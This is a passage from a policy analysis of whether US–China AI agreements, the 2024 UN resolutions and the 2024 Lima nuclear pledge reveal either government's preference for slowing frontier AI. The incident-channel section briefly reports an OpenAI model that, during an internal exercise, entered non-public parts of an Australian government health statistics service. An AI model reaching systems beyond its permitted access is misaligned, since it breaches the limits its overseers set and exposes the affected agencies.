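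The Geneva meeting is weak evidence by these standards. Technology specialists led the American delegation, while a specialist in relations with the United States led the Chinese one. Beijing may therefore have seen the meeting mainly as a way to manage that relationship, but it might put a diplomat in charge of any talks with a foreign government, and its technical agencies also sent people. The lack of a second round is just as hard to interpret, because a government of either type could reasonably have waited for the result of the American election in November 2024.

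### The 2026 dialogue

Trump and Xi's first summit of 2026, in Beijing in May, is easier to link to trade than to AI. It led to a US–China Trade Council, which looks for goods on which the two countries can lower tariffs, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The leaders may have discussed AI in Beijing, but the regular dialogue and the incident channel date from September.

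Talks on AI resumed a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington that month. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quoted a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry describing the exchange as the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Some reports called it simply the countries' first AI dialogue, although they had already held one in Geneva.

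Bessent and He far outranked the officials at Geneva, but this is only weak evidence that AI had become a higher priority for both governments. They were already meeting for the eighth round of trade consultations, so adding AI took a few hours at most. Both were also economic officials, so the choice of forum may reflect who was managing US–China relations in 2026 more than how either government wanted to handle frontier AI.

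The two governments announced the results on 26 September. Their texts match closely, apart from the names and slightly different November dates. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another exchange to follow, and say that the countries agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The American readout from Woodside had mentioned only risks and safety, not benefits. Neither text mentions testing, particular kinds of model or the pace of development. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, described the summit as ending "without a formal AI agreement".

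The Chinese list of eight outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), places AI seventh, between joint police work against drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas at the Atlanta zoo. It also includes tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of goods. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the leaders extended their trade truce by two months. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests that week.

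An agreement is even weaker evidence that a government cares about AI safety when it comes as part of a package. A government that cared nothing for AI safety might accept the dialogue to keep the tariff cuts on track, or because refusing one harmless item would have spoiled a state visit. The Chinese Foreign Ministry came close to linking the dialogue to the wider relationship in this way. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that two days after the announcement, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue "integral" to the stable relationship the leaders wanted to build. He also called it a pathway towards AI for good, and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide.

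Trump agreed to the dialogue even though he opposed limits on AI. His behavior that week is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether a leader with that view would agree to talk. According to Roytburg, Trump posted on 24 September that AI would be a big topic at the summit, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Two days earlier he had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) noted that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

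Trump may privately prefer restraint and have been bargaining. But if his statements reflect his real preferences, a president who prefers a lead to restraint accepted the dialogue within two days of publicly rejecting new limits. An analyst who had put the chance of such a president agreeing to talks well below 90 percent would have reason to raise that estimate, and so to treat other governments' agreements to talk as weaker evidence that they prefer restraint.

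Xi, standing beside Trump, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". He sounded more favorable to limits than Trump did, but both men accepted the same two sentences about a dialogue and a channel, so we can't tell from the accord whether their preferences differ.

### The exchange due in November

The September talks left most of the details for later. People close to the Chinese negotiators blamed a lack of time, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary on what the November dialogue should discuss. It was published by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk and what model behavior amounts to a serious loss of control. It then called for detailed rules on reporting incidents and a wider discussion in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

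Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to discuss keeping human judgment in command. He added that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide, and the plan included no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out.

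Pre-release testing is the agenda item closest to frontier restraint, because a government that can test a model before release might also delay it. But exchanging best practices means describing methods, which reveals much less than sharing results. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expected cooperation to begin with non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could hold back even that. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), which quoted him, also noted that China's public summary did not include the American agenda items, so Beijing had not publicly accepted testing as a subject, though it may have done so in private.

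As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails. According to BigGo Finance, he also said that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and he said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation. The Chinese readout, published by Xinhua, included Xi's call for human control of AI but mentioned neither guardrails nor a round of the dialogue.

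Caixin's column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (24 November 2026) argued that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The accompanying caption still gave November as the date for the next exchange. By early December, there was no public report that the exchange had taken place.

Officials may have met quietly, perhaps in Shenzhen, where Bessent had planned to accompany Trump. The governments may instead have decided that the leaders' conversation was enough, or the meeting may have been delayed. A short delay would mean little, since the first round took six months to arrange in 2023 and 2024. If a year passed without a meeting, while the leaders kept seeing each other and trade officials kept consulting, it would be harder to believe that either government considered the dialogue very important.

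### The incident channel

There had also been no public sign that the channel for AI incidents was operating. In September both governments promised to establish it, and in November Bessent still described it as something they had agreed to create. EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after receiving an alert.

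One real case shows how hard it will be to set a threshold for notification. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If a Chinese company's model had done this to an American agency, Washington might have seen an attack where Beijing saw a laboratory accident. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for a deliberate act.

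Supporters of the channel can fairly object that its main purpose is to prevent a disaster, which it could do even if it revealed nothing about anyone's preferences. If a serious misreading would do each country a harm of 20, on the same scale as before, and a working channel cut the yearly chance of one from 2 percent to 1 percent, the channel would be worth 0.2 a year to each government, probably far more than it costs to run.

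That calculation comes out the same for both types of government. One bent on winning the race also wants to avoid a conflict over a malfunction. It may even have more use for a channel than a government that expects a deal soon, because a fast race with few checks is likely to produce more incidents. The channel is worth having because it is useful to rivals whatever they want from AI, but for the same reason, a government's acceptance of it doesn't show which type it is.

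The Cold War hotline was also a good idea, though it was not a sign that Moscow would soon accept deep cuts in its nuclear arsenal. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and their leaders used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The Soviet arsenal still kept growing into the 1980s.

A channel also has to work in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis, and the balloon episode gives that view some support. Officials who have met several times may be more willing to take a call, though the minister's refusal was probably a political decision that familiarity would not have changed.

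Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a different sequence of steps to the UN Security Council the day before Trump and Xi held their White House talks. Roytburg reported that Amodei wanted countries to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and only then create a global alert system. The two governments began with alerts, which require the smallest concessions of the three steps.

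The terms the two governments eventually choose could make the channel more informative. As announced, it lets a government report an incident but does not appear to require it to. Yuyuan Tantian wanted binding rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and consequences for failing to report. A government with little to conceal could easily comply with such rules, but one hiding its most capable systems would have to choose, after an accident, between exposing them and breaking a promise that the other side might be able to check.

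## Co-sponsoring each other's UN resolutions in 2024

The leaders' statements on AI from Woodside and Lima were a sentence or two long. The two UN resolutions of 2024 run to several pages each and cover topics from testing AI systems to training workers, so they contain far more text to check for signs of frontier restraint. Each government also co-sponsored the other's resolution, although it could have stayed silent if it merely had no objection.

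### What the Assembly asked of states

The United States led the work on resolution 78/265, which promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal summary published for the American Society of International Law, notes that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules or international body to govern AI. The resolution also does not start work on a treaty.

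The resolution comes closest to setting a limit when it calls on states "to refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights (quoted in Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). This passage concerns use, so a company could train a model of any size without violating it. Each government also decides for itself whether its own systems comply.

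The Assembly also encouraged states to prevent and reduce risks before anyone deploys an AI system. This is a little closer to frontier restraint, because a government that found a danger in a new model might delay its release. But the resolution sets no level of danger at which a state should act. Both governments already had firmer rules at home. Biden had ordered developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the US government, and China had regulated generative AI services since 2023.

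China led the work on UN General Assembly resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). "Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. Of the resolution's 15 numbered paragraphs, six open with "calls upon" and five with "encourages", neither of which obliges governments to act. Only one of the six calls is addressed specifically to member states, and it concerns cooperation on infrastructure, knowledge and skills.

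Most of the requests in the Chinese text also come with conditions. States should make AI part of their national plans "where appropriate". Rich countries should transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government that dislikes the terms can refuse. Only the UN Secretary-General had a task with a deadline, which was to report on developing countries' difficulties at the Assembly's session after next, "within existing resources".

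China's resolution doesn't limit frontier development either. Its first paragraph lists "accelerating innovation" among the aims, but that phrase isn't evidence against frontier restraint, because a country could help poorer states use existing AI while slowing work on the most advanced systems.

| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
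| Co-sponsors | 123 | More than 140 |
| Main concern | Safe AI that respects human rights and helps development | Access to AI for developing countries |
| Nearest thing to a limit | A call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Advice to weigh risks when expanding the use of tools such as open-source AI |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |
| Limit on frontier development | None | None |

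### Joining at the end

China, Russia, Cuba and more than a hundred other countries took part in several months of negotiation over the American text, according to *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* (Lederer, 2024). But Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) reported that China became a co-sponsor only "at the last minute".

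The United States was also late to join the Chinese text. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces the draft of 25 June, which had 28 sponsors, including Cuba, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan but no Western country. The United States must have joined in the next six days, because it was a co-sponsor by the time the Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 July. The numbered paragraphs are the same in the draft and the final version, so Washington won no changes to them in that time.

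The United States may have won some concessions earlier. China's resolution repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" from Biden's executive order on AI and includes respect for human rights and intellectual property. It also refers to mutually agreed terms, which rich countries have long asked for in UN texts on technology transfer. With that wording, the United States could co-sponsor without promising to hand over anything.

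The resolution also gave China something it wanted, a paragraph calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The wording resembles China's usual complaint about American technology restrictions. The United States accepted the paragraph while controlling exports of advanced chips and preparing new limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI Access* reported that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, opposed the investment limits when the resolution passed. The US Treasury finalized the limits that October.

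China had accepted similarly awkward wording in the American resolution, in which the Assembly affirmed that people have the same rights online as offline, including throughout the life cycle of AI systems. China nonetheless kept its rule forbidding generative AI from producing content "inciting subversion of state power", a charge that Chinese courts have used against peaceful critics.

Both resolutions therefore had almost no compliance cost, meaning that governments could keep them while giving up almost nothing they would otherwise have done. If a critic accused either government of breaking a paragraph it had just endorsed, that government could reply that it read the paragraph differently. The Assembly created no procedure for complaints, so neither government had to defend its reading before anyone.

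The delays are harder to interpret. China may have disliked the human rights passages, or delayed co-sponsoring to encourage American support for the text it would propose a few months later. The United States may have responded in June with a delay of its own. Or officials in both capitals may have been slow to approve co-sponsorship. Even if the delays reflected reluctance, it could easily have been about human rights, trade or giving a rival a diplomatic success.

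### Why consensus hides differences

The Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, which shows only that no member objected strongly enough to demand a vote. Lederer wrote that consensus meant all 193 UN members supported the American resolution, and the US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that the members had "spoken in one voice".

Suppose we rate resolutions from 0 to 10 by how much they would restrict AI development. A lead-preferring government objects to anything above 3, and a restraint-preferring one to anything above 8. A text rated 1 would pass without a vote, whichever type each government is. Lead-preferring governments would object to a text rated 5 and so reveal their type, but a sponsor who wants consensus will hear of the objection during negotiations and weaken the text until they no longer object.

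The final version therefore shows what every member could tolerate, but not how much more any would have accepted. Negotiators who saw a text fall from 5 to 3 on this scale would know which governments had pushed it down, but outsiders rarely see earlier drafts. Both 2024 resolutions would rate close to 0.

Political scientists who estimate governments' preferences from UN votes face the same problem. In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017), Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten placed states on a single scale for each year from 1946 to 2012. The scale roughly reflects states' attitudes to the US-led liberal order. They treated "yes", "abstain" and "no" as ordered answers, and used information about the resolutions' content to separate real changes in a country's position from changes in the UN's agenda.

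A simplified version of their model shows why disagreement is so useful. Let *θ* be a state's position on the scale, and let *α* be the position at which a state would be equally likely to vote for or against a given text. If abstentions are left out,

probability of voting "yes" = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *α*))

If a text divides states at *α* = 0, a state at 1 votes "yes" with a probability of 73 percent and a state at −1 with a probability of 27 percent. A "yes" is 2.7 times as likely from the first state, so each vote is good evidence of where a state stands. If the text is so mild that *α* is −5, the probabilities are 99.8 and 98.2 percent. The ratio is only 1.02, so a "yes" hardly helps to tell the two states apart.

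Resolutions that pass by consensus are mostly mild, and they produce no recorded votes for a model like this to use. Many researchers had measured how similar two countries' foreign policies were by how often they voted alike. In *Consensus Voting and Similarity Measures in International Organizations* (2016), Frank Häge and Simon Hug showed that these measures can mislead if they leave out consensus decisions, because the share of resolutions that go to a vote changes considerably over time.

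For example, suppose two countries vote alike on 5 of the 10 resolutions that go to a vote in a year, while another 30 pass by consensus. They agree on 50 percent of the recorded votes. If consensus also counts as agreement, they agree on 35 of 40 resolutions, or 88 percent. Suppose the next year is the same, except that a third country demands votes on 10 of the resolutions that would have passed by consensus, and the two countries support all of them. Their agreement in recorded votes rises to 75 percent, although neither country has changed its positions.

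The 2024 resolutions belong in an account of US–China relations at the UN because they are examples of agreement that a list of recorded votes would miss. Leaving them out would make the two countries look more opposed than they were. But the resolutions don't show what either government would do when asked for something it didn't want to give.

### What a co-sponsor adds

Co-sponsoring is slightly better evidence than silence because it is optional. About 70 members let the American resolution pass without adding their names, and China could have done the same.

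Still, most of the co-sponsors had no company near the frontier of AI, so they can't have joined to show that they would hold one back. They had other reasons, such as hoping for technical help, pleasing the main sponsor, or supporting an uncontroversial text. The United States and China had most of these reasons too. Each also joined when the other's resolution was almost certain to pass, so refusing would not have stopped it and might have looked petty.

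Sponsoring a draft early is a stronger signal than joining late. An early sponsor can spend weeks defending the draft and persuading others, and shares some of the embarrassment if it fails, while a state that joins in the last days mostly adds its name to a success. China's late co-sponsorship of the American text should therefore barely change the analyst's estimate of 30 percent. Even the likelihood ratio of 1.06 used for the easy accord in the earlier example may be too high here.

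Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* carried the Associated Press's more hopeful judgment that the two rivals had been cooperating on important first steps. They did cooperate while quarrelling over tariffs and chips, which suggests that both saw some value in appearing constructive about AI. Vice President Kamala Harris went further and called the American resolution a historic step toward clear international norms. If such norms developed, they might one day make it embarrassing for a government to reject limits, but the resulting change in its behavior would not be evidence of what it had wanted in 2024.

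### What the drafts reveal

Writing a resolution reveals more about a government's priorities than co-sponsoring another country's resolution. The government that writes the first draft chooses the subject and decides what to put first, while a co-sponsor can only accept or refuse the text. Negotiation then brings in other countries' wishes, so the main subject of each 2024 resolution is the clearest evidence of what its drafter wanted.

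The Biden administration's resolution dealt with safety and rights. It lists many measures for making AI trustworthy, including better public understanding of what the systems can do, protection against discrimination, and good data management. Biden had told officials in an executive order to lead work on an international framework for managing AI's risks and using its benefits, and the resolution brought one version of that framework to the whole UN.

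China's resolution focused on access and capacity. According to Oneindia, Fu said China proposed it because the gap in AI technology between developed and developing countries was widening. He also wanted the UN, as "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", to have the central role in governing AI. Each country has one vote in the Assembly, and developing countries, many of them friendly to China, form a large majority. A bigger UN role would therefore tend to favor Beijing over Washington.

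The two texts overlap a good deal, however. The Chinese text has passages on safety, human rights and discrimination, and the American text has passages on financing, technology transfer and help for developing countries. Both contain the same promise to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries".

The overlap arose partly because both governments wanted support from developing countries. An American text that dealt only with safety might have looked like an attempt by rich countries to restrict a technology they already had. The United States gave poorer members something to support by tying safety to the UN's development goals. China then offered them a resolution devoted to their needs, which attracted more co-sponsors than the American one. Bloomberg described the two governments as competing to write the rules for AI and to portray each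 other as a destabilizing force.

This competition explains both resolutions well, whether or not either government wanted restraint at the frontier. Governments that prefer a lead and governments that prefer restraint both want allies, markets for their companies and a say in the rules. Neither resolution has a paragraph on frontier development, but that is also only weak evidence against a preference for restraint. Very few of the 193 UN members could build frontier systems in 2024, so a government that wanted a deal on slowing down might have raised it privately with its main rival instead of putting it before the whole Assembly.

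### The divided vote of November 2026

In 2025, the Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance. Consensus on AI broke down by February 2026, when the Assembly had to vote on appointing the panel's 40 members. The United Nations recorded 117 votes in favor, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China voted in favor, as did America's European and Asian allies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate."

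A much closer vote followed in late November. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions and includes all UN members, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Like the 2024 resolutions, the draft dealt only with non-military AI. It affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI and development, and supported the scientific panel and the global dialogue.

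The number of abstentions is uncertain. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on a UN press release, gave 47. Two Russian newspaper articles, Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) and Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), gave 42. Both totals are possible in a body of 193 members, and the difference does not affect the result.

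Parlamentskaya Gazeta, citing the Russian state news agency TASS, reported that China voted in favor, along with Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar. Kommersant listed the co-sponsors as Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, so China was not among them. The committee had approved only a draft, which the full General Assembly still had to consider in December.

This vote is more informative than the 2024 consensus because governments split. In the model above, the text divided states near the middle of the scale, where those voting "yes" and those voting "no" hold noticeably different positions. Countries also had to choose in public, knowing that they might annoy either Russia or the United States and the European Union.

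UN delegations often give a formal statement explaining their vote. According to EconoTimes, the United States said that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft went back on an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft did not duplicate anything.

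Some developing countries also had reservations. Mexico voted in favor but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia, one of the first 28 sponsors of the Chinese text in 2024, abstained. It said poorer countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in the next global dialogue.

These governments disagreed about what the UN should do, who should shape its work and whether Russia was trying to settle those matters too early. They were not arguing about how fast companies should develop frontier AI. A country's opinion of Russia probably influenced its vote too, particularly in Europe, where the war in Ukraine had made governments unwilling to help Russian diplomacy.

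The vote would be a poor measure of frontier restraint, as the European Union's position shows. The EU has passed much stricter AI rules than Trump would accept, and its members had supported the scientific panel in February, but in November they voted on the same side as the United States. Their "no" makes more sense as a judgment on this particular text and its sponsor than as opposition to limits on AI.

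China's "yes" fits what its officials have said since at least 2024 about the UN's central role. Suppose a Chinese government that wanted a larger UN role would vote for the Russian draft with probability 0.9, and one that did not would do so with probability 0.3. The vote would then have a likelihood ratio of 3 as evidence that China wants a larger UN role, enough to raise an analyst's estimate from 50 to 75 percent. But a China that prefers restraint and one that prefers a lead might support the draft with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.80, because both would gain from a forum in which China has many friends. As evidence that China prefers frontier restraint, the vote would have a ratio of only 1.06, the same as for the easy accord.

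The American "no" is also hard to interpret because the Trump administration had been voting against many UN texts, so each "no" reveals less about its position on AI. On the same day, it opposed a draft on trade, joined only by Argentina and Israel, and one on sand and dust storms because the text referred to meetings in Tehran. A year earlier, the United States had been one of two countries to oppose the committee's resolution on information technology for development, which passed by 174 votes to 2 with one abstention, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025).

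Even so, the 2026 votes are some reason to take the 2024 consensus a little more seriously. They show that a major power can refuse to support even mild, non-binding texts on AI, so American and Chinese support in 2024 was not automatic. The United States wanted to lead the UN's discussion of AI under Biden, but under Trump it wanted the UN to stay out of governing the technology. That change could matter for anyone hoping to build a global agreement.

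The vote is much weaker evidence about whether the United States would accept limits in a deal with China. Trump had accepted the AI dialogue with Xi just two months earlier. A president who preferred restraint might well want to negotiate with the government whose laboratories worried him most and leave out the other 191 UN members. A president who preferred a lead would have just as much reason to reject a UN role, and could have cast the same vote.

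## The 2024 Lima pledge on human control of nuclear decisions

Both UN resolutions of 2024 excluded military AI, but in Lima that November, Biden and Xi pledged to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This pledge was also harder to get than the earlier accords. China had avoided making one for at least a year, so its eventual agreement may have been a concession.

### The wording

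According to the American readout, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence doesn't mention AI. Its link to AI comes from its placement in the readout, between one sentence about the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety and another about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

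China published two accounts within four hours. The main readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the pledge, with "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but omits the risks of AI and its military development. A spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes all three points and uses "affirmed" for the pledge. The main readout was probably just a shorter account than the American one, though someone who read only that Chinese text might have thought Beijing disputed the American version.

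The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that the pledge's position in the last sentence of the main part of the Chinese readout might reflect reluctance. But the spokesperson's summary lists the pledge among the meeting's "common understandings", so Beijing wasn't hiding it, and there is better evidence of reluctance than the pledge's position.

Some of the wording in the White House readout may have come from China. In a December 2021 position paper, China asked states to apply military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", as quoted by Saalman (2026) in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The readout contains the same phrase. Chinese negotiators may have asked for it in return for the sentence on nuclear weapons.

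### What the pledge leaves out

The pledge covers only the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, which comes near the end of a longer process. Satellites and radars watch for an attack, analysts assess the sensor data, advisers present options, the leader decides, and officers pass on the order. The systems used in this process are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

American policy already went further than the Lima pledge. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The Lima pledge has no equivalent of "informing", so under it either government could let software decide whether a radar track is a missile and recommend a response,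 as long as a person made the final choice.

That gap matters because a leader who acts on a false warning can start a nuclear war without handing any decision to a machine. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warned that operators may trust an AI system too much and fail to check its output. They proposed that governments estimate the probability of an accidental launch by tracing how an error could get past each safeguard. They gave one in 10 million per year as an example of a limit.

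Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI warning system gives a false alarm of an attack once every ten years. If backup systems miss the error one time in 1,000, and people also miss it one time in 1,000, the yearly risk that a false alarm gets past both is 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in 10 million. If the staff come to trust the system and miss one error in 20, the risk rises fifty times, to one in 200,000. The government has kept its pledge in both cases, because a human makes the decision.

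The two governments also did not define "human control". The US military distinguishes a weapon with a human "in the loop", who must select and authorize each target, from one with a human "on the loop", who can only step in to stop it. The pledge doesn't specify which it requires, and Saalman found it unclear what China means by the term. Under the pledge's wording, a leader who had five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation and no way to check it would arguably still be in control.

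They also did not provide for verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to show that a command system has no setting that lets software launch them. Neither government would give a rival's inspectors access to that system.

Finally, the pledge does not limit AI development. Neither do later statements on the subject, such as General Assembly resolution 80/23 and Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military AI decisions. Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

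### Compliance cost

Even a narrow pledge can demand a lot of a government. A pledge's compliance cost is how far a government must change its plans to keep it. The idea comes from a dispute among political scientists in the 1990s. One group found that states usually keep their international agreements, even when nobody punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters much less than most scholars had thought.

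Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with treaties but rejected the conclusion drawn from this. They argued that most treaties require only "modest departures" from what states would have done without them, so states have little reason to cheat. They called the size of the departure the "depth of cooperation".

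They illustrated the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts few wrong notes in either. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces, and she can't tell that from the number of mistakes. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom negotiate agreements they expect somebody to break.

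Downs and colleagues drew several examples from arms control. The US–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building no new ones. SALT II, in 1979, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Both sides could largely meet such terms by carrying out their existing plans.

Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat. In one model of a tariff treaty, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each can punish cheating by suspending the treaty for a time. A two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. If the treaty cuts them by more than about 37 percent, the gain from cheating is so large that even a permanent suspension can't deter it.

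A weakness of the argument is that nobody can observe what a state would have done without an agreement. The paper also acknowledges that some deep arms treaties had little enforcement, including those that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic nuclear forces. It suggests that these treaties looked deeper than they were, because the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its forces anyway.

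The Lima pledge required almost no change from the United States, which had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022 and had put it in its own nuclear policy. In October 2024, a month before Lima, a US national security memorandum prohibited using AI to get around the procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

When a reporter in Lima asked how imminent the threat was, Jake Sullivan, who negotiated the pledge for Biden, answered that he was not saying anyone "was imminently going to hand over the control of nuclear weapons" to AI (White House, 2024). He was concerned about the long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. Officials announcing a new agreement have a strong incentive to emphasize the danger it averts, so his answer is fairly good evidence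 that Washington saw no plan on either side to give AI control of nuclear weapons.

How much China gives up by keeping the pledge is harder to estimate. The Soviet Union automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", built to launch missiles if its leaders were killed. Russia reportedly still uses it. Such a system appeals most to a country that fears losing its leaders or its weapons in a surprise attack. RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, gave estimates in October 2025 of roughly 600 warheads for China and 3,700 for the United States. Some Chinese scholars also worry that American AI will become good enough to find China's mobile missile launchers. A promise never to automate the launch decision could therefore rule out an option that China might one day want.

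But there is no public evidence that China planned to use that option. Using it would also mean that Xi gave up personal control over the country's most powerful weapons. Orders for a nuclear strike would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, to the launch units, according to a report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute that Saalman cites. A leader who has set up such a direct chain of command is unlikely to want a machine to decide for him. China's compliance cost was therefore probably low, though less clearly near zero than America's.

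### China's reluctance before Lima

Washington needed a long time to get the pledge, which is puzzling if keeping it would require so little of China. Sullivan announced in June 2023 that the United States would seek a global accord to keep a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, the Deccan Herald reported. Newspapers expected Biden and Xi to say something on the subject at Woodside that November, but according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the leaders did not even set up formal talks, and Sullivan was left to continue discussing it with Wang Yi.

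Other countries besides China also hesitated. In February 2023 the United States included human control of nuclear weapons in a draft declaration on military AI that it wanted other states to endorse. It removed the passage before publishing the final version in November because some governments, which US officials did not name, were not ready to accept it.

On 2 May 2024, State Department official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments (The Japan Times, 2024). Britain had already urged the other nuclear powers to do so in 2022. Less than two weeks after Dean's appeal, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. The Washington Times (2024) later reported that China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces at that meeting, citing Tarun Chhabra, who had helped lead the American delegation. But the rejection appears only in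 the newspaper's paraphrase, and the quoted words only set out the American position and say that all countries should adopt it.

China's clearest refusal came in September, at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. About 100 countries sent officials, and about 60 endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". One passage called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse the text, according to Fortune (2024) and GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024). Xi made the pledge in Lima nine weeks later.

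Sullivan has since given slightly different accounts of the negotiation. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that it took "more than a year" and that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". A month later, in the interview *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (PBS, 2026), he said it took "nearly a year" and called the pledge "relatively low hanging fruit". Sullivan has an interest in showing that his diplomacy achieved something, but the events at Woodside and Seoul support his main point, that China took a long time to agree.

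### Why Beijing may have changed its answer

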